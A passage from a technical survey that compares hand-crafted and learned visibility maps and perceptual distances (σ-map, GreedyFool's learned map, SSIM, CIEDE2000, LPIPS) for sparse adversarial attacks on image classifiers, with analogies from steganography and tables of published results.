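The projection has a simple solution. Let $d_{ij} = z_{ij} - x_{ij}$ be the change that the step requests for pixel i in channel j, relative to the original image. The σ-map allows only changes of the form $\lambda_i a_{ij}$, where $a_{ij} = \sigma_{ij} x_{ij}$. These lie on a straight line in colour space, and the closest point on the line to the requested change is at

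$$\lambda'_i = \frac{\sum_j a_{ij}\, d_{ij}}{\sum_j a_{ij}^2}$$

The attack clips $\lambda'_i$ to between −κ and κ, and further if a channel would leave the valid range. The result is $\lambda^*_i$. It then calculates how much closer to z the image gets if this pixel changes instead of keeping its original value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_j d_{ij}^2 - \sum_j (d_{ij} - \lambda^*_i a_{ij})^2$$

This is the gain. The attack keeps the changes to the k pixels with the largest gains and resets all the others.

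For example, take the brown pixel (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) from the earlier section, with σ equal to 0.5 in every channel and κ equal to 0.4. If the gradient step would add 0.3 to red only, λ′ is 0.64. Clipping reduces it to 0.4, and the pixel becomes (0.72, 0.48, 0.24), a lighter brown instead of a redder one. If the step would add 0.2 to red and subtract 0.3 from green, λ′ is exactly zero, so the gain is also zero and the pixel doesn't change, no matter how strongly the new colour would have affected the classifier.

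The projection needs only one formula per pixel and one sort. The σ-map depends only on the original image, so each pixel's limit stays fixed throughout the attack, whatever happens to the other pixels. The only constraint that links the pixels is that at most k of them may change. Because squared distances add up pixel by pixel, keeping the k largest gains handles this constraint exactly.

A learned map could supply the limits just as easily, as long as the attacker computes it before the attack starts. A limit on LPIPS would be much harder to project onto, because changing one pixel affects how much distortion the others can add.

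σ-PGD limits each pixel's change to κ multiplied by σ, which never exceeds about 0.69, and for colour images by the pixel's own value as well. The limit is therefore smaller than κ, though the two are easy to confuse. One reviewer of *GreedyFool* objected that its experiments had set κ equal to ε, the largest change GreedyFool could make. With both set to 10/255, a mid-grey pixel with σ = 0.2 in a colour image can change by only one level under σ-PGD, but by ten under GreedyFool.

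A map can also act as a filter, a cruder kind of limit. *SEGA* (2025), which attacks models that rate image quality, starts with a perturbation of the same size everywhere, then uses a JND map to remove it where it would be too noticeable.

### Weighting the gradient

*GreedyFool* converts its learned distortion map ϱ, where a high value means that a change is noticeable, into a weight p for each pixel:

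$$p_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \varrho_i \ge \tau_1 \\ \dfrac{\tau_1 - \varrho_i}{\tau_1 - \tau_2} & \tau_2 < \varrho_i < \tau_1 \\ 1 & \varrho_i \le \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

By default, $\tau_1$ is the 70th percentile of ϱ in that image and $\tau_2$ is the 25th. The 30% of pixels where a change would be most noticeable get a weight of 0, the 25% where it would be least noticeable get 1, and the weight falls linearly between the two thresholds. According to the supplement to *GreedyFool*, these weights give the attack more pixels to choose from than the raw map would, so it can succeed by changing fewer of them.

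The attack begins with an increasing stage. In each round, it multiplies the gradient by the weights, and selects the k pixels with the largest results among those it has not already selected. It then changes every selected pixel, including those from earlier rounds:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\Big(x_t + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \cdot \frac{g_t \cdot m}{|g_t \cdot m|}\Big)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient without the weights, m is 1 for selected pixels and 0 for the rest, and Clip keeps each change within ε. The vertical bars probably mean the largest entry. If they meant the sum, the average colour value would move by less than 0.01 levels per round with ε = 10 levels and 200 selected pixels. When ε is at least 128 levels, the attack adds one pixel per round. With a smaller ε, it adds one pixel in the first round, two in the second, and so on, reaching 210 pixels after 20 rounds.

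The weights do not appear in this update, so the map affects which pixels the attack selects but not how much it changes each one.

When the label changes, the reducing stage begins. The attack takes the pixel with the smallest change, restores its original value, and rescales the remaining perturbation to every strength from 1 to ε. If any of these images still fools the classifier, the attack keeps the one with the weakest perturbation. Otherwise it marks the pixel as necessary and moves on to the next. This stage doesn't use the map either, so it may remove a small, well-hidden change and keep a larger, more noticeable one. It can also enlarge the remaining changes to compensate for a pixel it has restored.

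The selected pixels are worth checking afterwards, because gradients can be poor predictors of the effect of adding a pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well gradients predict the effect of changing a whole pixel to an extreme value. On five ImageNet classifiers, partway through an attack, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.06 to 0.12 for adding a pixel and 0.43 to 0.65 for removing one. GreedyFool's increasing stage relies on gradients to choose which pixels to add, and it does not check that each addition helped. Its reducing stage chooses which pixels to remove by the size of their change instead of a gradient, but it tests every removal on the classifier.

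These measurements used no visibility map and no cap on the size of a change, so they apply most directly to GreedyFool with ε = 255. Gradients predict the effects of small changes more reliably, because the worst-case error grows with the square of the change while the predicted effect grows only in proportion to it. Capping changes at 10 levels instead of 255 therefore makes the possible relative error about 25 times smaller.

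A preference can also be part of the attack's objective. Shirian and Vadaei add a reward for putting the perturbation in the right places, which is approximately

$$R = \frac{1}{Db} \sum_i (M_i - 1)\, |\delta_i|$$

where D is here the number of pixel values, b is the allowed average change, and M is a map whose values average 1. Their map measures how important each pixel is to the classifier, but a visibility map in which high values mean "well hidden" would fit the same formula. Subtracting 1 means that the attack gains from changes where M is above average and loses from changes elsewhere. Without the subtraction, it would gain from making every change larger. The reward raised the share of the perturbation in the most important tenth of the image from about 11% to between 19% and 30%, without increasing the total.

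### Four pixels under three rules

The three rules can lead to different choices even with the same map and gradients. Suppose four greyscale pixels have the sensitivities in the table, where a high value means a change is noticeable. For the hard limit, assume each pixel may change by at most 40 levels divided by its sensitivity. For the soft weight, assume the 25th and 70th percentiles of sensitivity in the whole image are 2 and 8.

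| Pixel | Gradient | Sensitivity | Limit (levels) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 10 | 0.67 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 40 | 1 |

Suppose also that σ-PGD's gradient step, before any limit is applied, moves each pixel by as many levels as its gradient. The step would move pixel A by 40 levels, but the pixel can move by only 4, so its gain is 40² − 36² = 304. The rules give the following scores.

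| Pixel | Priority | Gain under the limit | Weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 304 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 140 | 8 |
| C | 3.5 | 49 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 25 | 5 |

If the attack can choose two pixels, Luo and colleagues' rule selects D and A, σ-PGD selects A and B, and GreedyFool selects B and C.

Pixel A lies in a smooth region but has a very large gradient. GreedyFool excludes it. σ-PGD ranks it first, because the map limits how much A can change but does not otherwise penalize it. Luo and colleagues' rule accepts A because its large gradient makes up for how visible a change there would be.

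The sizes of the changes also differ. σ-PGD changes A by 4 levels and B by 10. With ε set to 100 levels, GreedyFool would change B by 50 levels in its first step, five times σ-PGD's limit for B.

σ-PGD's choice also depends on the size of its gradient step. If the step is small enough to stay within every limit, the gain is just the square of the requested change, and the map has no effect on the ranking. If the step is far larger than the limits, the gain is roughly twice the requested change times the limit. In this example, a step 100 times as large would rank the pixels D, A, C, B, the same order as Luo and colleagues' priority. When Croce and Hein used σ-PGD to train more robust classifiers, the step averaged about 10 levels per colour value on CIFAR-10 images, so neither extreme describes it well.

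### Images that are smooth everywhere

A photograph of fog has few good places to hide a change. Under σ-PGD, most pixels can change by only a few levels, so the attack may fail. Luo and colleagues' attack can still rank the pixels, but it soon reaches its limit of 70 on D. If the local standard deviation is 0.01 everywhere, each round adds 20 to D, so the fourth round exceeds the limit. In foliage with a standard deviation of 0.2, each round adds only 1, which allows 70 rounds.

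In any photograph of 299 × 299 pixels, whether it shows fog or foliage, GreedyFool gives about 22,350 pixels a weight of 1 and about 26,800 a weight of 0. It can therefore change a quarter of the pixels in the fog by the full ε, but can't change 30% of the pixels in a forest, even if the forest could hide changes everywhere. The ramp between the thresholds uses the values of ϱ as well as their order, but adding the same amount to every value, or doubling them all, would leave every weight the same.

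The percentiles therefore discard whatever the GAN has learned about how noticeable changes are in one photograph compared with another. An attacker could keep this information by using the same thresholds for every image, for example by closing every pixel where ϱ exceeds 0.8, but some images might then have no open pixels. Percentiles leave open pixels in every image, which suits an attack designed to succeed on all of them.

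### Exchanging the maps

Any of these attacks could use either a hand-crafted or a learned map. The supplement to *GreedyFool* includes a version of the attack that uses the σ-map in place of ϱ. The attacker has to reverse the scale where necessary, because a high σ means "well hidden" and a high ϱ means "noticeable".

However, the attacks differ in what they need from a map. Dividing by a map makes sense only if its ratios are meaningful. If ϱ is 0.01 at one pixel and 0.1 at another, dividing by ϱ favours the first tenfold, even if nobody could see a change at either. Limiting each pixel's change requires values that correspond to actual brightness levels. ϱ could give a limit of 8(1 − ϱ) levels, the amount of noise allowed in the generator's training, but this would be very strict for a sparse attack. GreedyFool uses percentiles, so it needs little more than the right order of pixels within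 each image.

### Maps that never change

GreedyFool and σ-PGD compute their maps once, from the original image. The last line of Luo and colleagues' algorithm replaces the original image with the altered one, but the algorithm does not specify whether the next round recalculates sensitivity. Recalculating might not help, because the attack's own noise could then count as texture, as with AdvJND, and lower the estimated visibility of further changes.

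Keeping the map fixed causes the opposite problem, because an attack can destroy the texture that was supposed to hide its changes. The foliage row in the first section had the values 60, 140, 85, 170 and 45. With ε = 100, GreedyFool could set all five pixels to 100 without changing any by more than 70 levels. Repeated over several rows, this would leave a flat grey patch among the leaves, but the map would still mark the area as a good place to hide changes.

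All three attacks also treat each pixel separately, although opposite changes to neighbouring pixels may be easier to see than matching ones. Luo and colleagues' distance is the same in both cases, σ-PGD's limits allow both, and GreedyFool's weights do not depend on the direction of a change.

A map computed in advance cannot correct for this. GINA, the steganographic rounding method, deals with part of the problem by adjusting its penalties to account for changes already made nearby.

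## What fixed and learned maps achieve in attacks

A visibility map makes an attack harder because it keeps the attacker away from some of the changes that would fool the classifier fastest. The attacker has to change more pixels or fails more often, but hopes the changes will be harder to notice. Researchers have measured the extra pixels and failures fairly well, but whether the changes are harder to notice is much less certain, since nearly all of the evidence comes from machine detectors instead of people.

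### The price of the σ-map

PGD0 is a version of Croce and Hein's σ-PGD attack without the σ-map, and it may change up to k pixels to any colour. *GreedyFool* compares the two attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Any wrong label counts as a success in some tests, while others require a particular wrong label. The table gives the fooling rates.

| Images and goal | Pixels allowed | PGD0 | σ-PGD |
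|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 100 | 78.79% | 48.13% |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 200 | 92.61% | 61.88% |
| ImageNet, chosen label | 1,000 | 64.20% | 5.45% |
| ImageNet, chosen label | 4,000 | 93.10% | 25.52% |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 20 | 93.73% | 64.78% |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 100 | 99.44% | 74.33% |

When an attack can change 100 pixels, about 0.1% of an ImageNet photograph, the σ-map lowers the fooling rate by 31 percentage points. σ-PGD can make up for its limits by changing more pixels, but it needs 1,000 to fool 91% of the photographs, while PGD0 fools 93% with 200.

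σ-PGD's restrictions weaken the attack much more when the attacker needs a particular label. This may be because σ-PGD can only make a pixel lighter or darker, while pushing a photograph towards one class may require specific colours. The comparison cannot separate the effect of this colour rule from that of the limits on the size of each change. But the limits can weaken an attack considerably on their own. On MNIST's greyscale digits, where the colour rule doesn't apply, Croce and Hein found that changing 15 pixels without restriction left an ordinary classifier right on 3.6% of images, while changing 50 pixels within the σ-map's limits left it right on 49.2%. MNIST is an extreme case, because its plain backgrounds leave few places to hide a change.

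σ-PGD changes more pixels than PGD0 but alters each one much less. When PGD0 changed 200 pixels and σ-PGD changed 1,000, the ℓ2 norms of their perturbations were 7.13 and 3.13 respectively, so a typical pixel altered by PGD0 moved about five times as far from its original colour.

These pixel counts also depend on κ, the scale of the σ-map's limits. If *GreedyFool* set κ equal to ε, as one of its reviewers understood, then κ was 1 in the table above, and Croce and Hein's setting of 0.4 for colour images would have required changing more pixels. At ε = 10 levels, κ would be only 0.04, which barely lets most pixels change. σ-PGD then fooled 73.56% of the ImageNet photographs even when it could alter 80,000 of the 89,401 pixels in each, a result that reflects the choice of κ more than the map.

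Success rates also depend on the classifier. In Croce and Hein's ImageNet test, PGD0 succeeded on 39.3% of photographs by changing 100 pixels, about half the rate reported in *GreedyFool*. Croce and Hein's classifier sorted photographs into only nine broad groups, so a small change in its output was less likely to produce a wrong answer.

### Training on σ-map attacks

Defenders can use the σ-map as a threat model. In adversarial training, a model learns from images that an attack has altered, paired with their correct labels. Croce and Hein trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on several kinds of attack, then attacked 500 test images. The σ-map attacks used in training could change up to 120 pixels with κ = 0.6, while the test attacks could change up to 100 pixels with κ = 0.4. The table shows how often each classifier was right.

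| Training attack | No attack | σ-PGD, 100 pixels | σ-CornerSearch, 100 pixels | CornerSearch, 10 unrestricted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.38% | 27.6% | 52.4% | 2.2% |
| ℓ∞ limit | 79.90% | 50.4% | 63.6% | 10.8% |
| ℓ2 limit | 80.44% | 53.2% | 66.0% | 13.8% |
| PGD0 | 82.31% | 34.6% | 58.2% | 46.0% |
| σ-PGD | 76.24% | 62.8% | 67.6% | 5.6% |

Training on σ-PGD raised accuracy under σ-PGD from 27.6% to 62.8%. The attack turned about 69% of the ordinary classifier's correct answers into wrong ones, but only about 18% of the trained classifier's. Training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 percentage points. On MNIST, it raised accuracy under σ-PGD from 49.2% to 93.6% without lowering accuracy on unaltered images.

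A defender could get most of the CIFAR-10 benefit without a map. Training with a plain ℓ2 limit gave 53.2% and kept 4 more points of accuracy on unaltered images than training with a map. Against σ-CornerSearch, the two kinds of training differed by only 1.6 points, which is within the uncertainty of a 500-image test.

The protection also did not cover visible changes. Changing any ten pixels without restriction reduced the σ-trained classifier's accuracy to 5.6%, while a classifier trained on PGD0 kept 46.0%. Training with σ is reasonable if the defender only worries about changes that people would miss, but an attacker who doesn't need to hide the changes can ignore the map.

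Such figures measure how well a model resists the attacks tested, and a better attack could lower them. In 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reported on a CIFAR-10 model trained against a gradient-based sparse attack. The model classified 75% of images correctly when that attack changed 20 pixels, but only 35.2% when a random search changed the same number. Croce and Hein also used σ-CornerSearch, but it was weaker than σ-PGD against every classifier in the table, so it offers limited reassurance that their figures would hold against a better attack.

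### The price and gain of the learned map

The learned distortion map ϱ affects only how GreedyFool chooses pixels, so it is easy to remove. *GreedyFool* reports results with and without the map, and with and without the attack's second stage, which undoes unnecessary pixel changes. No colour value could change by more than 10 levels, and all four versions fooled the classifier every time. A neural network then learned to distinguish each version's images from clean ones, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

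| Version | Mean pixels changed | Median pixels changed | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 537.10 | 188 | 75.65% |
| Both stages | 426.77 | 161 | 75.35% |
| First stage with map | 607.22 | 243.5 | 68.50% |
| Both stages with map | 552.11 | 222.5 | 67.90% |

In the full attack, the map raises the median number of changed pixels by 38%, from 161 to 222.5, because the attack has to skip some effective pixels. The detector's accuracy falls from 75.35% to 67.90%, which removes nearly 30% of its advantage over guessing.

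The gain probably comes from where the changes are. In the version without the map, restoring unnecessary pixels lowered the median by 14% but detector accuracy by only 0.3 points. The map made the images harder to detect even though it increased the number of changed pixels.

The map also requires fewer extra pixels than making every change smaller. Lowering ε from 10 levels to 5 reduced the detector's accuracy by a further 8 points, about as much as the map did, but more than doubled the median number of pixels to 472.

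This is good evidence that using ϱ hides changes from a trained detector better than using no map, but it doesn't show that the map had to be learned. Many of the pixels that ϱ excludes are in smooth regions, and a fixed formula that excluded smooth regions might have worked about as well.

### Two maps in two different attacks

*GreedyFool* also compares how easily machines can detect its attack and σ-PGD. The test uses the neural network and also SRM, a steganalysis method based on hand-designed statistics of how pixels relate to their neighbours. The table shows the sparse attacks with ε = 255, which lets all of them except σ-PGD change a pixel to any colour.

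| Attack | Map | Pixels changed | Largest change (levels) | Fooling rate | Detected by SRM | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | None | 200 | 255 | 92.61% | 87.80% | 99.90% |
| σ-PGD | σ-map | 1,000 | 114 | 90.98% | 79.00% | 94.90% |
| SparseFool | None | 81 | 255 | 100% | 74.36% | 97.66% |
| GreedyFool | Learned | 27 | 255 | 100% | 61.54% | 94.02% |

SRM detects GreedyFool's images much less often than σ-PGD's, but the map may explain little of this difference. σ-PGD changes 37 times as many pixels, partly because it always uses its whole pixel budget, and the two attacks use their maps for different purposes.

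Because of these differences, the SRM column can't be used to rank the maps. SparseFool, an earlier sparse attack, uses no map, yet SRM detects its images less often than those of σ-PGD, which uses the σ-map.

The neural network detects the two attacks that use maps about equally well, with 94.90% accuracy for σ-PGD and 94.02% for GreedyFool. A trained network can easily find even 27 well-placed pixel changes when each can be as large as 255 levels. The map's 7-point benefit in the ablation applies to changes of at most 10 levels, and *GreedyFool* has no matching ablation for large changes.

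PGD0 and σ-PGD are a better comparison because they use the same search method and differ mainly in the σ-map and the number of pixels changed. The σ-map also helps against automated detectors. It lowered SRM's detection rate from 87.80% to 79.00% and the network's accuracy from 99.90% to 94.90%, even though σ-PGD changed five times as many pixels.

Finding out which map is better requires running the same attack with each one and changing nothing else. No experiment in *GreedyFool*'s main text does this. The supplement includes one that does, replacing ϱ with the σ-map, but it measures only pixel counts and machine detectability, so it cannot show which map hides changes better from people.

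Two more recent papers that discuss GreedyFool don't settle the question either. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a simplified form of GreedyFool's pixel selection and replaces the step that changes the pixels, rather than the map. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* cites GreedyFool but leaves it out of its experiments.

### Hidden from machines, visible to people

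*GreedyFool* tested its images only on machines. The paper's reason is that perturbations from existing attacks are already very small, so they are easy to hide from people but much harder to hide from machines.

That is plausible for dense attacks that change every pixel by a level or two, but less so for sparse attacks with large changes. *GreedyFool* describes SparseFool's changes at ε = 255 as obvious to a human. GreedyFool alters a third as many pixels at that setting, but its ℓ2 norm is nearly the same (2.66, against 2.87 for SparseFool), so its altered pixels change about 1.6 times as much on average. These changes may be harder to see because the learned map guided where they were placed, but confirming that would require human observers.

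SRM can rank attacks in the opposite order from people. It detected 99.42% of I-FGSM's images when that attack changed each colour value by at most one level, which hardly anyone would notice, but only 74.36% of SparseFool's, which have obvious specks. SRM detects faint disturbances spread over many pixels, so a few large ones affect its statistics less.

The neural network ranks I-FGSM and SparseFool more as a person would, with 86.15% accuracy for I-FGSM and 97.66% for SparseFool. But its scores depend on how well its training went. When GreedyFool's changes were limited to 2.5 levels, the network's accuracy was exactly 50.00%, while SRM detected 57.24% of the images. The network may have failed to learn from images that contained detectable traces.

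### The same question in steganography

Steganography allows a cleaner comparison between learned and hand-crafted maps. The steganographer can change only the cost map and keep the images, message length and embedding method the same. Every change is one level in size, so the maps differ only in where the changes go. The usual score is the detector's error rate, which is the average of its false-alarm and missed-detection rates. A higher error rate means the message is better hidden, up to the 50% expected from guessing.

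Yang and colleagues compared their learned map, UT-GAN, with the older learned map ASDL-GAN and the hand-crafted S-UNIWARD. The table gives SRM's error rates on 512 × 512-pixel photographs.

| Message length (bits per pixel) | S-UNIWARD | ASDL-GAN | UT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20.54% | 17.40% | 22.36% |
| 0.2 | 31.89% | not tested | 33.03% |
| 0.1 | 40.40% | 33.02% | 40.82% |

UT-GAN beats S-UNIWARD by 1.8 points for the longest message and 0.4 for the shortest. ASDL-GAN loses to S-UNIWARD by 3 to 7 points, so a learned map is not always better than a formula. The outcome depended on the generator's design. On smaller photographs, the error rate was 26.61% for UT-GAN and 22.26% for S-UNIWARD, but when Yang and colleagues put ASDL-GAN's generator into UT-GAN, its rate dropped to 20.29%, below S-UNIWARD's.

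HILL, the hand-crafted cost that combines three filters, is harder to beat. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (Chaumont, 2020) describes a later version of UT-GAN as equivalent to HILL when SRM is the detector. Chaumont sets aside the results from XuNet because it is a weaker detector and the basis of UT-GAN's discriminator. A map trained to fool one network should do well against that network, whether or not it hides changes from other detectors.

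Wang and colleagues, who developed the learned map GIFDL, say instead that UT-GAN outperforms HILL. Neither source gives figures for this comparison, but the other evidence fits well with the two being nearly equal. In Wang and colleagues' tests with SRM, HILL's average error rate was 0.3 points above S-UNIWARD's, and UT-GAN's lead over S-UNIWARD was not much larger. The images were different, so this is only a rough check.

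Newer learned maps do better than HILL, at least on images like those they were trained on. Wang and colleagues trained three of them, GIFDL, GMAN and GACL, on pictures from Stable Diffusion. GACL's generator also receives a copy of the image with the outlines emphasised. The researchers hid 0.4 bits per pixel and trained new detectors for each map, including the neural networks CovNet and LWENet. They repeated the test on pictures from Midjourney, another image generator, without retraining the maps.

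| Test images | Detector | HILL | GMAN | GACL | GIFDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | SRM | 27.72% | 30.78% | 33.68% | 33.99% |
| Stable Diffusion | CovNet | 20.73% | 27.10% | 26.95% | 29.40% |
| Stable Diffusion | LWENet | 23.12% | 27.25% | 22.44% | 30.52% |
| Midjourney | SRM | 26.56% | 23.79% | 24.19% | 26.34% |
| Midjourney | CovNet | 22.40% | 19.31% | 18.25% | 25.99% |
| Midjourney | LWENet | 16.63% | 17.99% | 15.27% | 24.99% |

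On Stable Diffusion pictures, GMAN leads HILL by 3 to 6 points. On Midjourney pictures, HILL beats GMAN against two of the three detectors and beats GACL against all three. GIFDL still clearly leads HILL against the neural networks but falls slightly behind it against SRM. The new generator may not be the only cause of these differences, because the Midjourney pictures had also been shrunk to half their width and height, which changes the fine detail that these maps respond to.

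Chaumont reports a more encouraging result for photographs, where UT-GAN's generator did not seem to perform worse on a different collection. How well a learned map transfers may depend on how much the new images differ from the training images. HILL is not trained, so it does not depend on training images in this way, though a designer may still have tuned its filters on certain images.

A learned map has the advantage that its designer can retrain it against a new detector. Some detectors estimate which pixels a steganographer is likely to change and examine those more closely. Yang and colleagues gave UT-GAN's discriminator the same information. The error rate of one such detector then rose from 20.27% to 22.30%, while SRM's barely changed.

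These results suggest that learning can improve a map but is unlikely to beat a good formula by much. GreedyFool's map might have a larger advantage over the σ-map than UT-GAN has over HILL, because the σ-map is much cruder than HILL. However, steganography can only show which map better hides changes from machines.

### Sparse attacks in 2025 and 2026

Sparse attacks have become much stronger since GreedyFool, and the leading ones use no visibility map. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* names sparse-AutoAttack as the current standard for testing models. Sparse-AutoAttack combines two versions of Sparse-PGD, which follows the gradient, with Sparse-RS, which tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack. The paper introduces GRS, a single attack that uses the gradient to propose changes and keeps only those that bring the classifier closer to an error. All of these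 attacks may set a chosen pixel to any colour.

The next table shows how often two ordinary classifiers were still right after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | ImageNet, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 23.5% | 48.2% |
| GreedyPixel | 61.1% | 42.2% |
| σ-zero | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| Sparse-PGD (projected version) | 8.7% | 3.7% |
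| GRS | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| sparse-AutoAttack | 5.7% | 2.6% |

Despite its name, σ-zero has nothing to do with the σ-map. It minimises a smooth approximation of the number of changed pixels.

PGD0, the basis of σ-PGD, now looks weak. With 50 pixels, it left the ImageNet classifier correct on 48.2% of images, compared with 3.3% for GRS. Some of σ-PGD's failures may therefore have come from its search method rather than the σ-map. A stronger search within the same limits might succeed more often, which would mean that the σ-map hinders attacks less than σ-PGD's results suggest, and that the defences Croce and Hein trained are less robust.

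The standard tests count how many images an attack can get misclassified by changing k pixels. A map that rules out useful pixels or colours can only lower that count, so the absence of maps doesn't show that they fail to hide changes.

GreedyPixel is the only attack in the table whose designers, Wang and colleagues, say it also puts changes where people are less likely to see them. It changes one pixel at a time, in an order set by the gradients of a second model, the surrogate. Wang and colleagues recommend an adversarially trained surrogate. They argue that its gradients are strongest on edges and textures, so the attack starts where the image is already busy. When they varied only the pixel order, this kind of surrogate gave better visual quality than an ordinary surrogate or a random order.

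GreedyPixel also had a lower average LPIPS on ImageNet than BruSLe, another sparse attack that needs only the classifier's outputs (0.0232 compared with 0.0616). But the two attacks search differently, so the order of the pixels is only one possible reason for the gap. The argument about edges also conflicts with the σ-map's ban on changes along horizontal and vertical edges. A surrogate's gradient shows what matters to a classifier, which may lead the attack to those edges.

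Visibility maps are still used outside these tests, as in Dutta and Zhang's 2025 patch attack. They would also be easy to add to GRS. The σ-map could restrict the colours available at each pixel, and a learned map could make GRS less likely to propose some pixels. Running GRS with each map in turn would compare the maps directly, which GreedyFool and σ-PGD cannot do, and with a much stronger search than either uses.

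## Distances between whole images, fixed and learned

A whole-image distance can penalise damage that a map computed in advance would miss, such as the flat grey patch that GreedyFool could leave among the leaves. But it is harder to use as a limit.

### SSIM

SSIM, which dates from 2004, slides a small window over both images and compares the pixel values inside it:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu\mu' + c_1}{\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2}$$

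Here μ and μ′ are the average pixel values in the original and altered windows, and σ² and σ′² are the variances. The covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$ is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure together. The constants keep the fractions stable where a window is black or flat, and are usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. Identical windows score 1. The usual window is 11 × 11 pixels, and the score for an image is the average over all positions.

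For a short example, treat the rows of five sky pixels and five foliage pixels from the first section as single windows.

| Change | ℓ2 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Sky, two pixels changed by +12 and −16 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Foliage, two pixels changed by +12 and −16 | 20 | 0.98 |
| Sky, every pixel 16 levels brighter | 36 | 0.997 |
| Foliage, every pixel set to 100 | 107 | 0.03 |

SSIM separates the first two rows, which no ℓp norm can do, and it gives the flattened foliage a very low score. Rearranging the second fraction shows why:

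$$\frac{2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\delta)}{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2}$$

The loss is the variance of the perturbation δ divided by the combined variance of the two windows. Var(δ) is 79 in both of the first two rows, but the denominator is 144 for the sky and 4,422 for the foliage, so the same change produces about 30 times as much loss in the sky. SSIM therefore includes contrast masking, in nearly the same form as MiPOD's steganographic cost, which divides the squared change by the local variance. In a flat window, only $c_2$ and the perturbation's own variance remain in the denominator, and noise with a standard deviation of about 7.6 levels halves the score.

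A uniform shift in brightness has no variance, so it changes only the first fraction, and only slightly in a bright window. That seems right for a slightly lighter sky, but the averaging is more of a problem. In a photograph of 299 × 299 pixels, SSIM averages 83,521 windows, and a single pixel lies in at most 121 of them. Even if changing that pixel reduced all 121 scores from 1 to 0, the average would fall by only about 0.0014. Winkler and Süsstrunk's observers looked for the spot where noise was easiest to see, so an average over the whole image may be a poor guide to whether anyone would notice a sparse attack.

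### Colour difference and the PerC attacks

Software often computes SSIM on brightness alone, in which case a change of colour at constant brightness costs nothing. CIEDE2000 covers this gap. It is a standard formula for the difference between two colours, from the International Commission on Illumination. It first expresses each colour as lightness L, chroma C (how vivid the colour is) and hue H, and then combines the three differences:

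$$\Delta E = \sqrt{\Big(\frac{\Delta L}{S_L}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\Delta C}{S_C}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\Delta H}{S_H}\Big)^2 + R_T \frac{\Delta C}{S_C}\frac{\Delta H}{S_H}}$$

The S terms account for people distinguishing some colours more finely than others, and $R_T$ corrects for an interaction between chroma and hue. The designers of CIEDE2000 fitted these terms to data from large studies of human colour vision. The formula is fixed, but it is based on more human data than any of the maps from research on adversarial attacks.

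Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, show that two perturbations can be equal in every ℓp norm but differ in visibility. On a patch of saturated green, random noise of up to 15 levels leaves visible speckles when added to the green channel, but the same noise is invisible in the blue channel.

Two attacks use this colour difference, and both measure it over a whole image as the ℓ2 norm of the per-pixel differences. PerC-C&W modifies C&W, an established attack, to penalise this norm instead of the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. It needs a slow search for the right balance between this penalty and the rest of the loss, and the best balance varies from image to image. PerC-AL avoids the search by alternating between two kinds of step. Until the classifier gives the label the attacker chose, it steps towards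 that label. Once the attack succeeds, it takes steps that reduce the colour difference, and if the label changes back, it steps towards the chosen label again. At the end it keeps the successful image with the smallest colour difference.

The table shows results on 1,000 photographs at the largest computing budget. Every attack made the classifier give the chosen wrong label every time. DDN is another attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 norm, computed here on pixel values from 0 to 1.

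| Attack | ℓ2 | Largest change (levels) | Total colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.6 | 112 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57 |

Compared with DDN, PerC-AL's perturbation is 38% larger in ℓ2 but has about half the colour difference. PerC-AL was built to minimise colour difference, so the lower figure alone is weak evidence about visibility, and Zhao and colleagues support it with example images rather than a test with observers. The comparison does show that the two measures are only loosely related. An attacker who minimises colour difference can make changes twice as large at the most altered pixel.

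The larger changes have a modest benefit. When the attacks had to fool the classifier with high confidence, 7.2% of PerC-AL's images also fooled a second network, VGG-16, compared with 5.7% of DDN's.

CIEDE2000 treats each pixel alone, so it does not account for contrast masking. Zhao and colleagues added some masking by multiplying the colour difference at each pixel by one minus the local standard deviation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In their example, this moves the perturbation from smooth regions into busy ones. They acknowledge that neither ordinary attacks nor PerC attacks do well in smooth regions of dull colour, such as an overcast sky, which lack the texture or strong colour that would hide a perturbation.

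### LPIPS

Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced LPIPS in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) and tested it on networks trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet and VGG.

To compare two images, LPIPS follows these steps:

1. Run both images through the network and record the outputs of several layers, usually five. Each layer gives a grid of positions, with a list of numbers (one for each channel) at every position.
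2. Divide each list by its length, so that its squares add up to one.
3. Subtract the altered image's list from the original's at each position.
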